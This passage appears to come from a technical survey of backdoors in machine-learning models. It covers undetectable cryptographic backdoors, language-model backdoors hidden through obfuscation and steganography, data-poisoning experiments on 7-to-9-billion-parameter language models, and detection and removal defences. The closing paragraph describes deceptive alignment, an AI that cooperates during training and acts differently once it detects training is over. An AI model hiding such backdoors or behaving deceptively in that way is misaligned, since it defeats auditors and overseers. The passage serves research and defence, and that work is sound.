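$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

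Every term changes sign, so the classification flips. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones. That is a version of Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A statistical method such as spectral signatures therefore can't find the backdoor unless it can also solve those lattice problems.

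The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A client with proof that the trainer had used both would still be exposed, unless the client had also supplied or checked the random numbers. The attacker gives up some secrecy in return, since anyone who has both a triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other to recover $k$, which triggers the backdoor on every input.

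Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The proof instead assumes that a hidden direction in noisy data is hard to find when the direction involves only a few features.

### Deeper networks and language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the full-access proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have. The original paper didn't test the construction on any real network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the Fourier version and describes which parts are harder to build than the theory suggests.

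Other researchers have extended the theory. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies it to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee for deep networks, that no test could detect the backdoor even with unlimited computing power.

For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its output stays the same but its workings are unreadable. An attacker can't change words by invisibly small amounts, so the language-model scheme also uses ideas from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary text. The guarantee compares a backdoored model with honest models that have also been obfuscated, so an auditor who expected ordinary weights could refuse an obfuscated model. *Undetectable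 Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the strongest form of obfuscation as still impractical.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* discusses another approach, in which the attacker writes cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. No efficient auditor can then find an input that activates the backdoor, even with full access to the model, but an auditor might still detect that the backdoor exists. None of these results appears to prove that a backdoor in an ordinary, unobfuscated language model can be undetectable to an auditor with full access.

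### Whether poisoned data could do the same

The attacker in the 2022 proofs is a dishonest trainer. Someone who only contributes data can't write a signature check into the weights or choose the random numbers, so the proofs don't show that poisoned data alone could plant such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it probably couldn't, because defenders can find poisoned examples by their spectral signatures. That is weak evidence, since attacks with hidden triggers had already evaded this defense.

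*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a better argument about one kind of poisoning. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. If the attack works, the training algorithm has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same algorithm and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning can't plant it.

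Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the sequence was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Both sides scored about 50% on the hard rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their hard-rule training examples, which they had partly memorised without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

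The defender in this proof already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor searching for an unknown trigger lacks. Kaneko tried to obtain some by running Piccolo, an existing trigger-search method, on the poisoned models with a known payload. This worked for triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together, though it usually needed more training examples. It mostly failed for triggers that required ten.

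Learning the rule also doesn't always mean being able to produce a trigger. In the signature construction, the public key is enough to recognise a valid signature but not to create one. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did when they taught models a secret phrase that never appeared in the training text. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

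### Triggers that are natural features

Even without cryptography, a defender may be unable to tell which examples are poisoned. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images tended to classify other things as cats when the researchers added a hat to them. Someone with no intent to attack could have produced much the same dataset by photographing cats in hats.

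Some natural features act as triggers without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the whole picture "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. As with the subpopulations that Jagielski and colleagues studied, the training data alone isn't enough to tell.

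Every defence therefore relies on some assumption. Spectral signatures rely on poisoned images having unusual features, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, although a trigger such as a hat can be large. Voting among separately trained models works well only if the features that matter appear in many examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average score for the given label on examples with a certain feature, when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

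$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A working backdoor must raise $g$ from a low value to a high one with relatively few examples, so its strength must be large at some point. A stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and the researchers argue that a defender would then have no reason to single out the planted one.

To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the prediction for every other. Poisoned images strongly reinforce one another. The detector searches for groups of images that do this, scores each image by how often it appears in them, and removes the top 10%. The table shows how often models correctly classified triggered images in four of the eight attacks tested, alongside two earlier defences:

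| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| False labels | 5% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label, altered images | 5% | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label, unaltered images | 10% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Of the three methods, only the new one worked well in all four cases. It lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points, and training 100,000 large language models would be impossible.

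In one of the other attacks, the assumption failed because half of the poisoned images were already enough to plant the backdoor. Adding another image changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. But the researchers had diagnosed it by looking at images they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

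*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Their method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x+y$ directly, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes:

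$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the answer is right if all three calls are. All three are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), even if $P$ always gets $x+y$ itself wrong. Without knowing which inputs are faulty, the user can repeat this with 101 random values of $u$ and take the most common answer. The chance of an error is then at most about 1%.

A backdoored model is also correct on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. If the true answers follow a nearly linear function, a defender who wants the answer for an input $x^*$ can choose two random points on a straight line with it, at distances $r$ and $r'$. The model's answers at those points, $a$ and $a'$, give an estimate for $x^*$:

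$$\frac{r'a-ra'}{r'-r}$$

The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Each point on its own is a uniformly random input, so the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted it. Averaging the model's outputs on inputs close to $x^*$, a common defence against evasion, is less safe because the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

This correction needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. But small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie at similar, large distances from $x^*$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees.

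The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate on average, which the defender can test with clean data, and the true answers have a known mathematical form. An attacker who controls the model can't affect whether the second condition holds, but tasks such as recognising photographs or writing text probably don't meet it. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

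### Checking one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ and then receives a random trigger $x^*$. The attacker builds a function $f^*$ of the same type that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

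The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is:

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big)$$

VC is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in Manoj and Blum's theory, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is a million, a reliable defence is possible only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one ordinary input in a million. The defender repeatedly trains new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers. Most of these samples contain no input that the attacker changed, so a majority of the new functions usually gives the answer for $x^*$ that the suspect function would give without a backdoor.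 If the suspect function gives a different answer, the defender rejects the input.

This exact strategy is too slow to use, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, with an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose a tree has 1,000 branches and the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{40}$. The trigger must then follow a branch of at least 20 questions in either the honest or the backdoored tree, because two shorter branches would overlap on too many inputs. A random input reaches such a branch in the honest tree less than 0.1% of the time ($1{,}000/2^{20}$). The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 20 or more questions, without training anything.

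No such defence works for every efficient program. If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, an attacker can build circuits for which no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and the triggered input.

Christiano and colleagues became interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates during training but behaves differently when it detects that training is over. They acknowledge that their positive results may not apply to this case, because nobody would choose the "trigger" at random in deceptive alignment. However, the AI's developer would have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in their game lacks.
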